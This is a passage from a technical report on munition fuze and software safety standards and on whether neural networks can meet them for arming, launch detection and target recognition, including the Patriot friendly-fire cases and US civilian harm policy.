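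Redington lists the current numerical limits for launched munitions:

| Stage | Highest acceptable probability of arming | Highest acceptable probability of the warhead functioning |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

Safe separation is the shortest distance from the launcher at which an explosion would pose an acceptable hazard to the launcher and its crew. The calculation that Soto describes assumes the warhead explodes as soon as it has traveled the minimum arming distance.

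A limit of one in a million is less strict than it sounds. If an army bought two million shells that each exactly met the limit, it could expect two of them to arm before launch. Early arming does not always cause an explosion, but the people near those two shells would lose their main protection against one.

MIL-STD-882E leaves most of the design to the program, whereas the fuze standard requires certain design features. A program that omits one of them has to explain why to a fuze board.

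These strict rules are practical because the task is narrow. A fuze's safety logic has to establish that the weapon has been launched and has travelled a safe distance. Engineers can describe both conditions in terms of physics, which nobody can do for the appearance of a tank.

### The main design requirements

*New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) presents the planned revision, and Janow chaired the Army's fuze board at the time. The department published the revision five years later, so some of the final wording may differ. At least two of a fuze's safety features must be independent, and the designers must minimize the chance that one cause defeats both. The fuze must be able to arm only through a sequence of actions that follows from sensing the environment during and after launch.

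Firing an artillery shell accelerates it violently and spins it rapidly. A fuze that requires both conditions stays safe if the shell falls off a truck, because the fall may jolt the shell sharply but will not spin it thousands of times a minute. After firing, a delay keeps the shell from arming until it is far enough from the gun.

The parts that control arming must serve no other purpose, and designers must isolate them functionally from the rest of the munition. If isolation is technically impossible, any outside component, including software, that helps to release a safety feature becomes part of the fuzing system and must meet the standard too. The weapon program must then explain the lack of isolation to the review authority and show that the design still meets the safety requirements.

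Engineers check the numerical limits with a fault tree. If both of two independent safety features must fail before the fuze can arm, and each fails once in 1,000 cases, the chance of early arming is:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

This is exactly one in a million. According to Redington, however, the Army fuze board's guidance puts the failure probability of software and microprocessor logic at around 100 percent. If a neural network replaced one of the two features, the calculation would become:

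1 × 0.001 = 0.001

The result is a thousand times the limit. The guidance also applies to handwritten software, so this arithmetic alone is not a reason to treat networks differently. Redington allows engineers to lower a cautious first estimate if they can justify doing so. They can base that justification on a few lines of fixed logic, but not on a network's weights.

### Rules for programmable logic

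Many modern fuzes use programmable chips in place of mechanical parts. The Department of Defense's *Technical Manual for the Use of Logic Devices in Safety Features* (2012), or JOTP-051, covers devices from individual logic components to microcontrollers, which are small computers on a chip. It warns that designers can implement any of these devices unsafely. The NATO standard STANAG 4187 now incorporates the manual.

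The requirements of JOTP-051 are the same as those of its March 2011 predecessor, which Hughes (2011), in *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices in the Implementation of Safety Features*, explains clause by clause. The reasons in the table come from Hughes, and the last column applies each rule to a network whose weights no longer change:

| Rule for the logic in a safety feature | Reason | Could a frozen network comply? |
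|---|---|---|
| Use the least complex device that can practically do the job | Complex devices may have modes of operation that nobody recognized | Only if no simpler logic could do the job |
| Prevent reprogramming or alteration by the environment, and keep the logic out of volatile memory | The safety feature must not degrade | Yes, if the weights are permanent |
| Where logic devices implement every safety feature, use dissimilar devices for at least two | One cause is less likely to defeat both | In hardware, yes, but two networks could learn the same mistake from the same data |
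| Make the finished logic replicate the documented design | The approved design must be the one in the fuze | The weights can match a file, but the file does not describe the intended behavior |
| Partition the safety features physically and functionally, where all of them use logic devices | One feature must not subvert another | Yes with separate devices, but not within one network |
| Disclose, document and assess every function in the device | Undocumented functions can compromise safety | No |
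| Document the complete logic flow, including inputs, outputs, timing and how events depend on each other | Reviewers must be able to understand and verify the design | Only for the arithmetic |
| Produce every device with an identical configuration | Production must be consistent | Yes |
| Document and control the development tools | The device must match the intended design | Yes, if the program also controls the training data and software |

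A network that retrains itself in the field fails the reprogramming rule. A frozen network can satisfy that rule and several others, but the main difficulty is that nobody can list everything it does.

Fixed arming logic might have three yes-or-no inputs: strong acceleration, rapid spin and the end of the delay. There are eight combinations, and only one permits arming. Reviewers can check all eight, along with the order in which the conditions occur. Suppose a network instead receives 100 acceleration readings, each with 256 possible values. The number of possible inputs is:

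256¹⁰⁰ = 2⁸⁰⁰

The number of possible inputs to the network has 241 digits. Fixed logic that receives the same readings has just as many, but an engineer can follow how a rule such as "acceleration stays above this value for this long" sorts all of them. The network's developers cannot write down the complete rule it uses to sort them.

Hughes gives the purpose of the documentation rule as understanding and verifying the design. A developer could argue that a network complies because its logic flow is fully known, since it only multiplies, adds and compares, but this satisfies the rule's wording better than its purpose. Redington similarly says the fuze boards need to know in detail how a fuze works and accept "no secret sauce". A contractor could give the board every weight and still be unable to say which kinds of truck vibration the network would misclassify as a launch.

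Very small networks are the exception, because an engineer can completely analyze a network with two physical inputs and a few units. In the earlier example, the desert-trained network's score always equaled the difference between two brightness values. Once engineers know that, they can program the difference directly, and the rule about the least complex device favors doing so. A learned component small enough to pass the analysis will usually have a simpler replacement.

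### An exclusion without a ban

The exclusion of learned components follows from the general rules on isolation, simplicity, disclosure and analysis. None of the rules bans such components by name. The logic-device requirements that Hughes presents do not mention machine learning, and the foreword to the 2017 fuze standard does not list it among the significant changes.

Related guidance comes closer to an explicit prohibition. In *Unmanned System Safety Precepts*, Fornoff (2018) told a fuze conference that designers should physically and functionally partition both safety-critical software and "non-deterministic software". The slides class data processing as "verifiable" and machine learning as "non-verifiable". These precepts are for unmanned systems and are not fuze requirements. A developer could also reply that a frozen network is repeatable, but a fuze board would still object that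 its behavior is unknown.

Because no rule bans learned components by name, a program can propose a learned safety feature without asking for an exemption. The fuze board would then have to decide whether the design meets each rule or its intent. Under the published requirements, the board would probably reject the design, but the argument would be about the evidence that it complies.

### What a network may decide

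Barth (2026), in *Picatinny's Army Fuze Safety Review Board provides safety behind the scenes*, reports that today's fuzes have AI features for detecting targets. This is compatible with the exclusion because target detection and arming are different functions. A network may choose a target, an aim point or a burst point. It may also send a request to arm, provided that fixed logic decides whether to permit it.

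Suppose a loitering munition is still on its transport truck when its camera network recognizes a passing tank and sends an arming request. The fixed logic blocks the request because it has sensed no launch. Twenty minutes later, the munition is in the air and well away from its crew. The network sends the same request, and the fixed logic allows it. In both cases, the fixed logic does not treat the network's recognition of the tank as evidence of launch.

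Redington calls a software-controlled trigger a "perfect example" of something engineers can assume will always fail, as long as a reliable safety feature blocks its effect. They then don't need to analyze the trigger's internal logic for this purpose. But the assumption makes the fixed logic responsible for the whole safety limit. If the fuze has armed early with probability A, and the trigger then fires with probability T, the chance of an early explosion from this cause is:

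P = A × T

Before the weapon leaves its launch tube, the limits are one in 10,000 for arming and one in a million for functioning. A design at the arming limit needs a T of no more than one in 100 to meet the functioning limit. If the trigger is a network and engineers set T to 1, the chance of arming must be below one in a million, which is a hundred times stricter than the arming limit in the table. Otherwise, the designers need another fixed block that keeps the trigger from working inside the tube. A learned function on the permitted side of the boundary can therefore still require stricter or additional safety logic.

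Designers can also cross the boundary by accident. Suppose the network that finds targets in camera images also detects that the ground is moving away, and the fuze uses this output to release a safety feature. Under Janow's isolation requirement, the network would then be part of the fuzing system and have to meet the fuze standard. It would also break the rule that arming logic serve no other purpose, because it finds targets too.

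Fixed logic mainly protects the people who store, carry and launch the weapon. Once the munition has launched and reached safe separation, the logic permits arming whether the network has found a military target or a civilian one, so a fuze with no safety faults can still detonate at the wrong target.

### Drones and weak launch signals

Fuze rules developed around weapons whose launch is hard to mistake for anything else. A small drone takes off gently. These rounded figures are invented, but they show the problem, with 1 g being the acceleration due to gravity:

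| Event | Acceleration along the direction of travel | Duration | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launch | 40 g | 0.1 seconds | 39 m/s |
| Truck pulling away | 0.2 g | 7 seconds | 14 m/s |
| Small drone climbing | 0.3 g | 3 seconds | 9 m/s |

A simple acceleration threshold easily distinguishes the rocket's launch from the truck's motion. It can't reliably do this for the drone's takeoff, because a bumpy road would also exceed any threshold low enough to detect every takeoff. The drone also doesn't spin rapidly, so the fuze can't use spin as a second condition.

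In standard handling tests, a fuze must remain safe to use after a 5-foot fall and safe to dispose of after a 40-foot fall, according to Soto. The longer fall ends at about 15 meters per second, faster than the drone in the table is climbing. A fall and a takeoff produce different sensor readings because a fall ends in a very short shock, but the fuze must distinguish the drone's mild motion from years of ordinary transport as well as from accidents.

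Unlike an artillery shell, a drone that finds no target may also return and land beside its operator with an armed warhead. The designers therefore need a dependable way to make the warhead safe again, and the operator needs to know that it has worked.

DiMartino, Sebasto and Kowal (2025) report in *Lethal unmanned aerial systems* that the Army's Armaments Center was developing a safe-and-arm device for drone munitions that complies with the existing standard, MIL-STD-1316. The center's engineers evidently think drones can meet the standard, but the article does not explain which conditions would release the safety features.

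The fuze engineers have also written new guidance for weapons under remote control. Ostar-Exel and Picinic describe JOTP-057 as covering "safe and recoverable" fuzing systems for armed drones. It is optional, and MIL-STD-1316 remains mandatory. NATO planned to ratify a matching agreement on remotely controlled systems, STANAG 4809, in September 2026. Ostar-Exel and Picinic also list the standard for hand-emplaced ordnance, such as demolition charges, among those that guide unmanned systems. That standard covers the safety of manual operations and could be relevant when a soldier prepares a drone's warhead by hand.

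An earlier document gives the boards some flexibility over designs that arm on command. Fuze safety features should normally be together, but some weapons cannot be built that way. For those weapons, according to the DoD Fuze Engineering Standardization Working Group, which develops these documents, a program may use a suitable command-arm design if the services' safety authorities agree and the program has acceptable reasons. The guidance does not replace the basic requirements of MIL-STD-1316 or make every command good evidence of launch. The receiving circuit might be unable to distinguish an operator's command from a network's request, so the program still has to show what prevents either from arming a warhead on the ground.

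### A learned estimate of launch or distance

A developer might propose training a network to recognize takeoff from several weak signals, such as vibration, air pressure and motor speed. The network could well do better than a simple threshold on any one signal. It would also sense the launch environment, as the standard requires, so a general rule against AI is not an adequate response to the proposal.

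The network would need a very low error rate to meet the pre-launch limit alone. Suppose it checks for takeoff ten times a second during the last minute on the ground, making 600 decisions. To keep the total chance of a false launch signal below one in a million, each decision could be wrong only about once in 600 million, assuming that mistakes are independent. With power for an hour, the figure would be once in 36 billion. This is one more reason to apply power to safety logic as late as practical, as Hughes recommends.

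Testing whole launches is more realistic than testing single decisions, but by the 3/p rule from earlier sections, the program would need about three million independent minutes (almost six years) of pre-launch recordings without a false signal. The recordings would have to include the rough roads, ship engines and careless handling that the drone will experience.

The developer could reply that the network does not have to meet the limit alone. If a second, conventional safety feature fails once in 1,000 cases, the network needs only to match that rate, and showing this takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. This is the best technical case for a learned safety feature, because a program could afford such a test.

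If two safety features each fail once in 1,000 cases, the chance that both fail is one in a million only if their failures are independent. Suppose 1 percent of each feature's failures have a common cause, such as a truck whose vibration resembles flight. The combined chance of early arming then rises to about 11 in a million. Independent failures alone already reach the limit of one in a million, so any common cause would push the total over it. Two sensors on a small drone are likely to have some common causes of failure, and the network's developers may not know which vibrations it responds to.

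A time delay does not guarantee safe separation for drones and loitering munitions, because they can turn around. A munition flying at 25 meters per second travels 500 meters in 20 seconds, which may be far enough if it flies in a straight line. But if it flies in a circle with a circumference of 500 meters, it will be back over its operator when the delay ends. A network could estimate the actual distance from the camera image, but it might confuse one field with another.

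A safer arrangement would let the network block arming but never permit it. The fixed logic would confirm launch and distance without the network, which could then block arming if it detected the launch site below. If the network is properly isolated, engineers can assume that it never blocks arming, and the fault tree gives the same result as for a design without it. A program could therefore benefit from the network without relying on it to meet the one-in-a-million limit. Some attacks would fail, however, because a network that wrongly blocked 5 percent of valid arming requests would disable one munition in 20. The fixed logic would also still need its own evidence of launch, so this arrangement would not solve the problem of weak launch signals.

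### Pressure to relax the exclusion

There is little public argument for letting a network release a safety feature. The program of NDIA's *Future Force Capabilities Conference & Exhibition* (2024) lists an Army talk called "AI/ML-Enabled Safety Environments for Collaborative Munitions". In fuze terminology, "environments" are the launch conditions that permit arming, so the title suggests that Army engineers were at least studying whether a learned component could supply evidence of launch. Another talk, by an engineer from the defense company L3Harris, concerned "AI-Controlled Triggering", which sounds closer to the accepted use of AI for deciding when to detonate. Both talks had restricted distribution, and their titles are weak evidence of what the speakers recommended.

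The fuze community has not published a direct reply to such proposals. Ostar-Exel and Picinic list AI and machine learning, unmanned munitions, and complex logic devices among the technical developments affecting their standards. A revision of JOTP-051 is in progress. They consider the standards "well positioned" to support the department's priorities, so they do not appear to plan to abandon the existing principles, though the revisions could still add specific conditions for learned components.

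The 2011 revision of the logic-device rules is an example of how such a change might happen. The previous version required every logic device in a safety feature to be non-reconfigurable. The fuze engineers then accepted some devices that store their logic as electric charge, which can leak away. The fuze must check the memory of these devices before use, and a separate, fixed device must compare the result with the correct value. The engineers could relax the rule because this check addressed the specific danger that the stored logic might have changed. The same check on a neural network would show whether its weights were intact, but not whether the network could misclassify a truck ride as a takeoff.

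## NATO AOP-52 and allied practice

NATO's *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems*, known as AOP-52, covers weapon software in general and programmable chips, whereas fuze rules cover only one part of a munition. NATO issued the current version, Edition B, on November 29, 2016. Member nations record their agreement to use it in STANAG 4452. The Standards.ie catalogue lists the 2016 version of STANAG 4452 as the latest.

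A common method saves work when one ally buys another's munitions. If Norway buys the truck-mounted rocket launcher from the United States and both countries use AOP-52, Norwegian reviewers can start from the American hazard list, ratings and test results, and concentrate on what will be different in Norway. Most of the software might need review only for a different truck or radio. The camera network that blocks firing when someone is standing behind the tube would also need review for months of snow, which the American images may hardly cover.

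Allies that share evidence do not necessarily accept each other's approvals. AOP-52 does not override any national policy or standard. The US Air Force, for example, requires its own certification of a munition even if a foreign government has already approved it.

NATO calls AOP-52 "not a compliance document but a reference document", but most sentences in its design chapter use "shall" or "must". These requirements become binding when a buyer writes them into a contract. Under NATO's usual approach, the buyer and supplier start with all the requirements and remove those that do not apply. They sign the remaining list and, for each requirement the supplier will not meet, record the reason and the resulting risk.

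### The process and the criticality matrix

Under AOP-52, engineers list the hazards and look for causes in hardware, software and human error. They then write safety requirements, trace them through the design and code to the test results, and assess the remaining risk. This closely resembles the American process because the software method in MIL-STD-882E is partly based on an earlier edition of AOP-52. NATO took definitions from American, British and Australian standards, including Australia's DEF(AUST) 5679 (1999) on buying safety-critical computer systems. Edition B of AOP-52 came out four years after MIL-STD-882E but cites only older versions of the American standard.

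The program collects its evidence in a safety case, which must show that the weapon is safe for a given use in a given environment. A shorter safety assessment report summarizes the argument for managers and operators. American boards receive much of this material in a technical data package.

NATO's criticality index also combines severity with a software control category:

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
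|---|---|---|---|---|
| I Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| II Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| III Redundant backup | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| IV Not safety related | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Categories I to III closely match the American categories 1 to 3. Category IV is for software that neither controls safety-related hardware nor provides safety-related information, so NATO has no equivalent of the American "influential" category for software that only advises. There seems to be no good reason for Category IV software ever to have an index of 3.

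The missing category matters for the loitering munition whose network draws boxes around possible targets. An American program would probably propose category 4, with an index of 3 for a Catastrophic mishap. Under NATO's definitions, information that people use to make safety decisions belongs in category III at best, and only if several independent safety measures cover each hazardous event. Category III gives an index of 2. In a similar example, AOP-52 classes software as safety-related when it recommends firing a missile but an operator has to commit the missile to launch.

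The two methods also differ in how much code they expect someone to read. NATO recommends these tasks for the coding stage:

| Index | Work on the code |
|---|---|
| 1 | Walk through the code, have independent reviewers check it, analyze it for safety, review the safety-critical functions, and build in fault detection and tolerance |
| 2 | The same without the independent review, and with safety analysis only of the most important modules |
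| 3 | Review the safety-critical functions, and build in fault detection and tolerance |
| 4 | No specific tasks |
| 5 | Follow the normal development plan |

Under MIL-STD-882E, the designers of the rocket's arming command could avoid code-level analysis by adding a launch switch and meeting the conditions for category 3. AOP-52 would still recommend analyzing the most important modules, even with the switch. For a Catastrophic mishap, the NATO matrix never gives an index above 3, so a learned function always needs some code review, no matter how many independent safeguards it has.

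AOP-52 describes several depths of code analysis. An analyst might inspect only the program's layout, or its structure and how it manages memory. The deepest analysis follows the machine code through the processor's registers and memory. For a neural network, even this would show only that the processor had multiplied and added the right numbers.

The consequences of skipping tasks are less definite than in the American system, where skipping them for software with an index of 1 automatically makes its contribution to risk High. According to NATO, doing less than the recommended work increases uncertainty and risk, and an appropriate authority has to accept any unacceptable risk that results. Even if a program completes the tasks, the safety team has to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, which generally means that reducing it further would take effort out of proportion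 to the benefit.

### No rules for machine learning

AOP-52's chapters on process, design and testing do not mention machine learning or neural networks. NATO uses "autonomous" in the same narrow sense as the American standard.

The guidance is inconsistent about relying on software instead of human judgment. Its overview describes operators leaving the control loop because software can make accurate decisions "without emotion or doubt". A later passage warns that each generation of users trusts computers more, and that many now believe the computer over their own senses. Faster weapons also leave operators less time to question the computer's output.

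An accident described in one annex shows that software can be dangerous even when it does exactly what its specification requires. A vehicle on exercise was carrying practice missiles on one side and live missiles on the other. The operator tracked a friendly aircraft and pressed the release button to simulate firing a practice missile. The software was allowed to choose the best weapon for the target. The vehicle's radar was blocking the practice missile's view, so the software switched to a live missile and launched it. The pilot took evasive action, but the missile exploded close to the aircraft.

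The operators' training had not covered this feature, and the switch was easy to miss on the display. Still, a reviewer could have found the rule in the specification and asked what would happen with both kinds of missile on board. If a network had learned the same preference from data, the reviewer would not have found it in any document.

### Design requirements for a learned component

NATO's generic design requirements come from accidents and near misses in earlier systems. They apply regardless of what the software does, unless the buyer and supplier remove them. Applying four of them to neural networks gives mixed results:

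| Requirement | Network trained by the launcher program | Pretrained model from a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| At least two people know each module's design, code, testing and operation thoroughly | They can know the code, data and tests, but not what each weight contributes | They may know little beyond the user manual |
| The software has no undocumented or unnecessary features, and every line of code matches a requirement and a test | Every line may match, but learned behavior has no line of its own | The model has probably learned to recognize many things the weapon does not need |
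| The design prevents the code from modifying itself | A frozen network complies, but one that learns in use does not meet the rule's purpose | The same, and the program must also control updates from the supplier |
| Safety-related functions do not run on safety-related inputs that the software cannot verify | Ordinary code can verify an image's format, but not whether the network interpreted it correctly | The same |

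A network that learns in use would change the weapon's behavior without review. A developer might still argue that it does not break the rule on self-modification, and it does satisfy the rule's wording, because its weights are data and the code stays the same.

The rule on inputs could have the largest practical effect. Code can check that the camera image is recent and the right size, and reject a frame that is all zeros. But the network's conclusion that nobody is behind the tube is also an input to the firing function. A lenient reviewer might accept a check that the network's score lies between 0 and 1, while a strict one would want the conclusion verified another way, such as by a pressure mat behind the launcher, before the launcher can fire.

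Some requirements seem easy to meet only because they were written for ordinary programs. NATO recommends that a module fit on one printed page so that people can read it. The loop that runs a neural network may well fit on one page, but ten million weights, printed 500 to a page, would fill 20,000 pages.

The rules for updates suit machine learning better. A change to a fielded safety-critical function must be issued as a complete replacement for the modified module, with a clear version number, and testers must repeat all the tests for that function. A weapon program can follow these rules for a retrained network by issuing the whole set of weights and running all the tests again.

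### Buying a pretrained model

AOP-52 has separate guidance for previously developed software, which includes commercial products, older military software and reusable libraries. One of its process charts places most open-source software under the rules for commercial products. A pretrained vision model would therefore fall under this guidance whether the program bought it or downloaded it for free.

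NATO describes off-the-shelf software as a way to reduce cost, but with a high safety risk. It must meet the same level of rigor as new software that handles the same hazard. But suppliers often provide only user documentation, and the product usually contains functions the buyer does not need. The highest level of rigor also applies to these unused functions. If a model recognizes a thousand kinds of object and the weapon uses only one, this could mean examining what the model does with the other 999.

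The annex illustrates the danger with a research aircraft that had no backup flight controls. Its engineers reused software from similar vehicles that were already flying. During testing, they had switched off part of that software because it conflicted with other functions. The day before the first flight, they ran the complete system on the ground with that part switched back on. It wrote invalid values over safety-related data, and the flight control channels reset one after another until none was working.

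If a product lacks adequate design documents but its source code is available, NATO calls for a full safety analysis. Without the source code, testers have to run the product under heavy loads, with inputs from across the full range and values outside it. Models with downloadable weights fit neither case well because the buyer has the code and weights, but often not the training images, which are the closest thing the model has to a specification.

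Testing must also ensure that a poorly documented commercial product cannot cause a hazard through a single failure or be the only control over a hazard. This rule would exclude a purchased network that selects and attacks targets if nothing else could stop it. NATO suggests surrounding weaker software with a "wrapper" of purpose-built code that controls how it interacts with the weapon. A wrapper, like the area and time limits on a loitering munition, would not catch a misidentified target inside the permitted area.

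NATO accepts service history only if there are reliable records of use and failures in similar applications over similar periods. It must also be clear which version of the model produced the records. If a supplier's model had processed billions of holiday photographs for other customers, even a good record on that task would be weak evidence that the model is safe to use in a weapon.

The guidance describes how a harmless feature became lethal in a new application. A coalition company used a GPS device, intended as a locator beacon for search and rescue, to mark an enemy convoy for an attack aircraft. The device briefly lost power and, when it restarted, transmitted its own position. The aircraft's guided weapon then hit the company using it. Sending its own position makes sense for a rescue beacon, and a pretrained model may have similar behaviors that suit only its original purpose.

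A program would probably retrain the model on military images. NATO treats changes to existing software as new software, so the retrained model would need its own evidence. If the supplier retrains the model specially for the program, it becomes a subcontractor and must follow the program's whole safety plan. The buyer would then have a better claim to see the training data, although the supplier may refuse the contract on those terms.

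### British rules for munition software

The British Ministry of Defence's code of practice *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2024) supports a one-sentence regulation on munitions. The regulation requires an accountable person to ensure that the rigor of development matches the software's contribution to the hazard. The risk must also be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

The ministry has no development standard of its own for military software. The developer proposes a published standard and explains how it will meet the ministry's objectives, and the accountable person must agree. The preferred standard is IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, followed by the civil aviation standards. A developer can propose another standard, but someone independent must first evaluate whether it is suitable.

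The buyer and supplier should also agree on the extent and depth of the safety evidence before signing the contract. According to the Ministry of Defence, programs often overlook this step and then receive poor or incomplete evidence. For a learned component, this is the time to decide what will replace code analysis, while the buyer can still choose another supplier.

The ministry's software safety standard, Def Stan 00-055, has six objectives. The launcher's camera network could meet some of them more easily than others:

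| Objective | Application to the camera network |
|---|---|
| Define safety requirements that manage the software's contribution to hazards | The launcher must not fire when someone is behind the tube |
| Preserve their intent when engineers break them into smaller requirements | The choice of images and labels replaces most of the smaller requirements |
| Demonstrate that the software meets its safety requirements | The program needs statistical tests under each important condition |
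| Identify and mitigate hazardous behavior, including the generation and use of data | The wording is broad enough to include mistakes in training data |
| Match the level of confidence to the software's contribution to risk | The program must justify how many tests it ran and how varied they were |
| Address the safety consequences of adaptive behavior | This applies directly if the network learns in use |

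None of the objectives requires anyone to read source code, so a developer can offer evidence better suited to a neural network. But the published standard chosen for the program may still require the code tasks. For example, DO-178C at its strictest level requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which reveals almost nothing about a network's weights.

The code of practice does not mention AI. It attributes software failures to bugs, which enter through poor requirements or mistakes in turning a design into code. The ministry considers a rigorous development process the only viable protection, because testing cannot show that software is free of bugs. This account omits dangerous behavior that a network learns from its data. The ministry has a separate directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, which applies across defense.

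A body with software safety expertise, independent of the developer, examines the safety claims, the arguments for them and the evidence behind those arguments. The results contribute to the munition's overall safety case, as part of the wider safety management system in Def Stan 00-056 (also written 00-56).

### Task lists and safety cases compared

The American method relies more on prescribed tasks, while the British method relies more on a reasoned safety case, although American programs also submit hazard analyses and British developers also follow standards that contain their own tasks. A reviewer working from a task list can most easily object that the program left something out, while a reviewer reading a safety case can most easily object that the evidence does not support the conclusion.

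A task list lets a buyer put the work into a contract and estimate its cost. It also makes evidence comparable across programs, and even an inexperienced reviewer can notice a missing code analysis. Omissions are also harder for a persuasive engineer to explain away. But when the software is a neural network, program staff can complete a task without learning anything about the weapon's behavior.

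A safety case for the launcher could begin with the claim that the chance of firing with someone behind the tube is below one in 100,000 per launch. Suppose exercise records show that a person is there in one launch attempt in 100. The network misses one person in 100, and a loader's hand switch wrongly permits firing in one case in 100. If these events are independent, the chance is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

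This is one in a million, well within the limit. But a reviewer might find that the network misses half of all people in snow. The chance for a launch in snow is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01, or one in 20,000, which is five times the limit. The program could forbid launches in snow, add another safeguard, or collect more images and retrain the network. The reviewer could also ask whether a tired loader is more likely to forget the switch at night, when the network performs worst.

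Following NATO's guidance on safety cases, programs should report counter-evidence as well as supporting evidence, state their assumptions, and list any limits on the weapon's use. If a network fails to detect people in snow, the safety assessment report should therefore include those failures, even if the network's average score is excellent.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want the system approved. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had not dealt with the fire risk. Many of those involved had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway, and preparing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. Independent reviewers can challenge such assumptions, but to review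 a neural network they need to understand statistics and training data as well as weapons.

NATO ranks the evidence for a safety case. Analysis showing that dangerous faults are absent comes first, followed by measurements from real or realistic operation, then demonstrations and reviews, and finally evidence of good design and a good development process. Analysis can seldom show that a large neural network has no dangerous faults, so the network's safety case has to rely mainly on measured performance. A record that the program finished its tasks is process evidence, which NATO would use only to support the main argument.

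A buyer can combine the two approaches by requiring the program to state which claim each completed task supports. A report of 100 percent MC/DC could then support the claim that the network's arithmetic code works, but not the claim that the network detects people in snow.

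## Target misidentification: safety hazard or legal question

Weapon safety reviews mostly protect people on the side using the weapon. The carrier fires of the 1960s killed American sailors, and the boards created in response to such disasters concentrated on storage, handling, launch and early arming. Weapons were meant to cause harm at the target, so safety engineers had little say in what to attack. Commanders made that decision with advice from lawyers.

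This division made sense while people chose the targets. If an artillery shell lands on the coordinates its crew entered, the shell has worked, even if it hits a hospital. A learned target recognizer, however, does part of the choosing. Suppose a loitering munition dives on a bus because its network classified the bus as a tank. The munition has still worked as built, since no part has broken, the code has run correctly, and the weights are the ones the testers examined. If the contract required 99 percent accuracy, the mistake may even be within the specification.

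### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

System safety already covers one kind of misidentification. If a crew mistakes friendly troops for the enemy and kills them, the launch is deliberate but the deaths are unintended, so the event fits the MIL-STD-882E definition of a mishap.

Patriot, an American air defense system, caused two such mishaps during the invasion of Iraq. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its computers classify them, and it can launch interceptors with little human involvement. On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot.

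A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered models from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked the codes for one identification mode. The battery's main communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had little access to the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide and had received little training in recognizing false alarms.

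The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It criticized the identification systems, the poor exchange of information between units, and the largely automatic operation, which relied on crews trusting the software. It noted that Patriot had engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 allied flights. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone eventually.

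In the Tornado case, investigators could read the classification criteria and see that they were too broad. If the system had used a neural network instead, they could only have examined its training data and run more tests.

### The case for treating misidentification as a hazard

The same network error can kill allied soldiers or civilians. A network that mistakes a certain model of truck for an armored vehicle will do so whether the truck carries friendly troops or a family. A review board that examines the risk to friendly troops has already done most of the technical work needed to examine the risk to civilians, and it would be strange to leave civilians out of the review.

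The existing definitions allow a safety review to treat target misidentification as a hazard. The severity table in MIL-STD-882E counts any death as Catastrophic and does not distinguish between victims, and the Navy study of package-delivering robots classified delivery to the wrong person as a Catastrophic mishap.

Developers choose the training images, the score at which the munition may attack, and any second sensor long before a commander receives the weapon. The commander can keep the munition out of a town but cannot retrain its network at short notice. If nobody examines the recognizer during development, the developers have no formal reason to reduce its mistakes, even though they could do so most easily.

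Part of the Army already works this way. Mutuel, whose office handles aviation and missile safety, includes friendly forces and noncombatants in the hazard analysis for drones launched from aircraft. The office's list of people whose losses count includes noncombatants, commanders and aircrew, but not the enemy. The office uses STPA, which can find accidents in which no part fails, so the analysis could include an attack on the wrong vehicle by a drone whose recognizer is working. However, Mutuel lists missing guidance and requirements among the office's current problems, so an engineer who finds such a hazard may have no agreed limit to compare it with.

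### What the civilian harm plan changed

In August 2022 the Secretary of Defense approved the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*. One of its objectives was to reduce the risk of target misidentification, but the change to the safety standard came under a different objective, which concerned understanding the civilian environment. Action 4.k, which Hales quotes, required the department to include features that protect civilians in the safety reviews of future weapons. Its examples were "render safe, pre-planned post-launch abort, and scalable yield", which are ways to make a weapon harmless, call it off in flight or reduce its explosion. These features can limit the damage from a mistake, but they don't make a recognizer more accurate.

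The department issued Change 1 of MIL-STD-882E in September 2023, three days before the plan's deadline. The new foreword commits the department to "mitigating risk of civilian harm". Change 1 also defines civilian harm as casualties and damage to civilian objects from military operations, with other effects considered "to the extent practicable". Programs already had to document the requirements that apply to a system and pass them on to subcontractors. Change 1 added "Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) requirements" to the standard's examples of such requirements, which also include pollution rules and noise standards.

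The definition and the paragraph on requirements are in the sections that the Department of Defense requires as a minimum for any system safety effort. But a program only has to record the civilian harm requirements that apply to it, so if nobody has set a limit on how often a recognizer may mistake a bus for a tank, the program has no such limit to record. The changes Hales lists include no error limit and no duty to treat misidentification as a hazard. The wording Hales quotes from the amended standard also omits the three features named in action 4.k.

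The new definition is too broad to be a good basis for a hazard list anyway, because it includes harm from lawful attacks on the right target. The Stimson Center, a research organization, considers the department's similar definition of December 2023 too narrow, because it includes wider effects on civilians only as far as practicable. Even that definition covers the harm caused by a recognizer that confuses buses with tanks.

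Much of the policy was formally still in place in 2026. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), Instruction 3000.17, had made the plan standing policy. The department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, still cited that instruction in a June memorandum (Department of War, 2026). Change 1 also remains part of the current safety standard.

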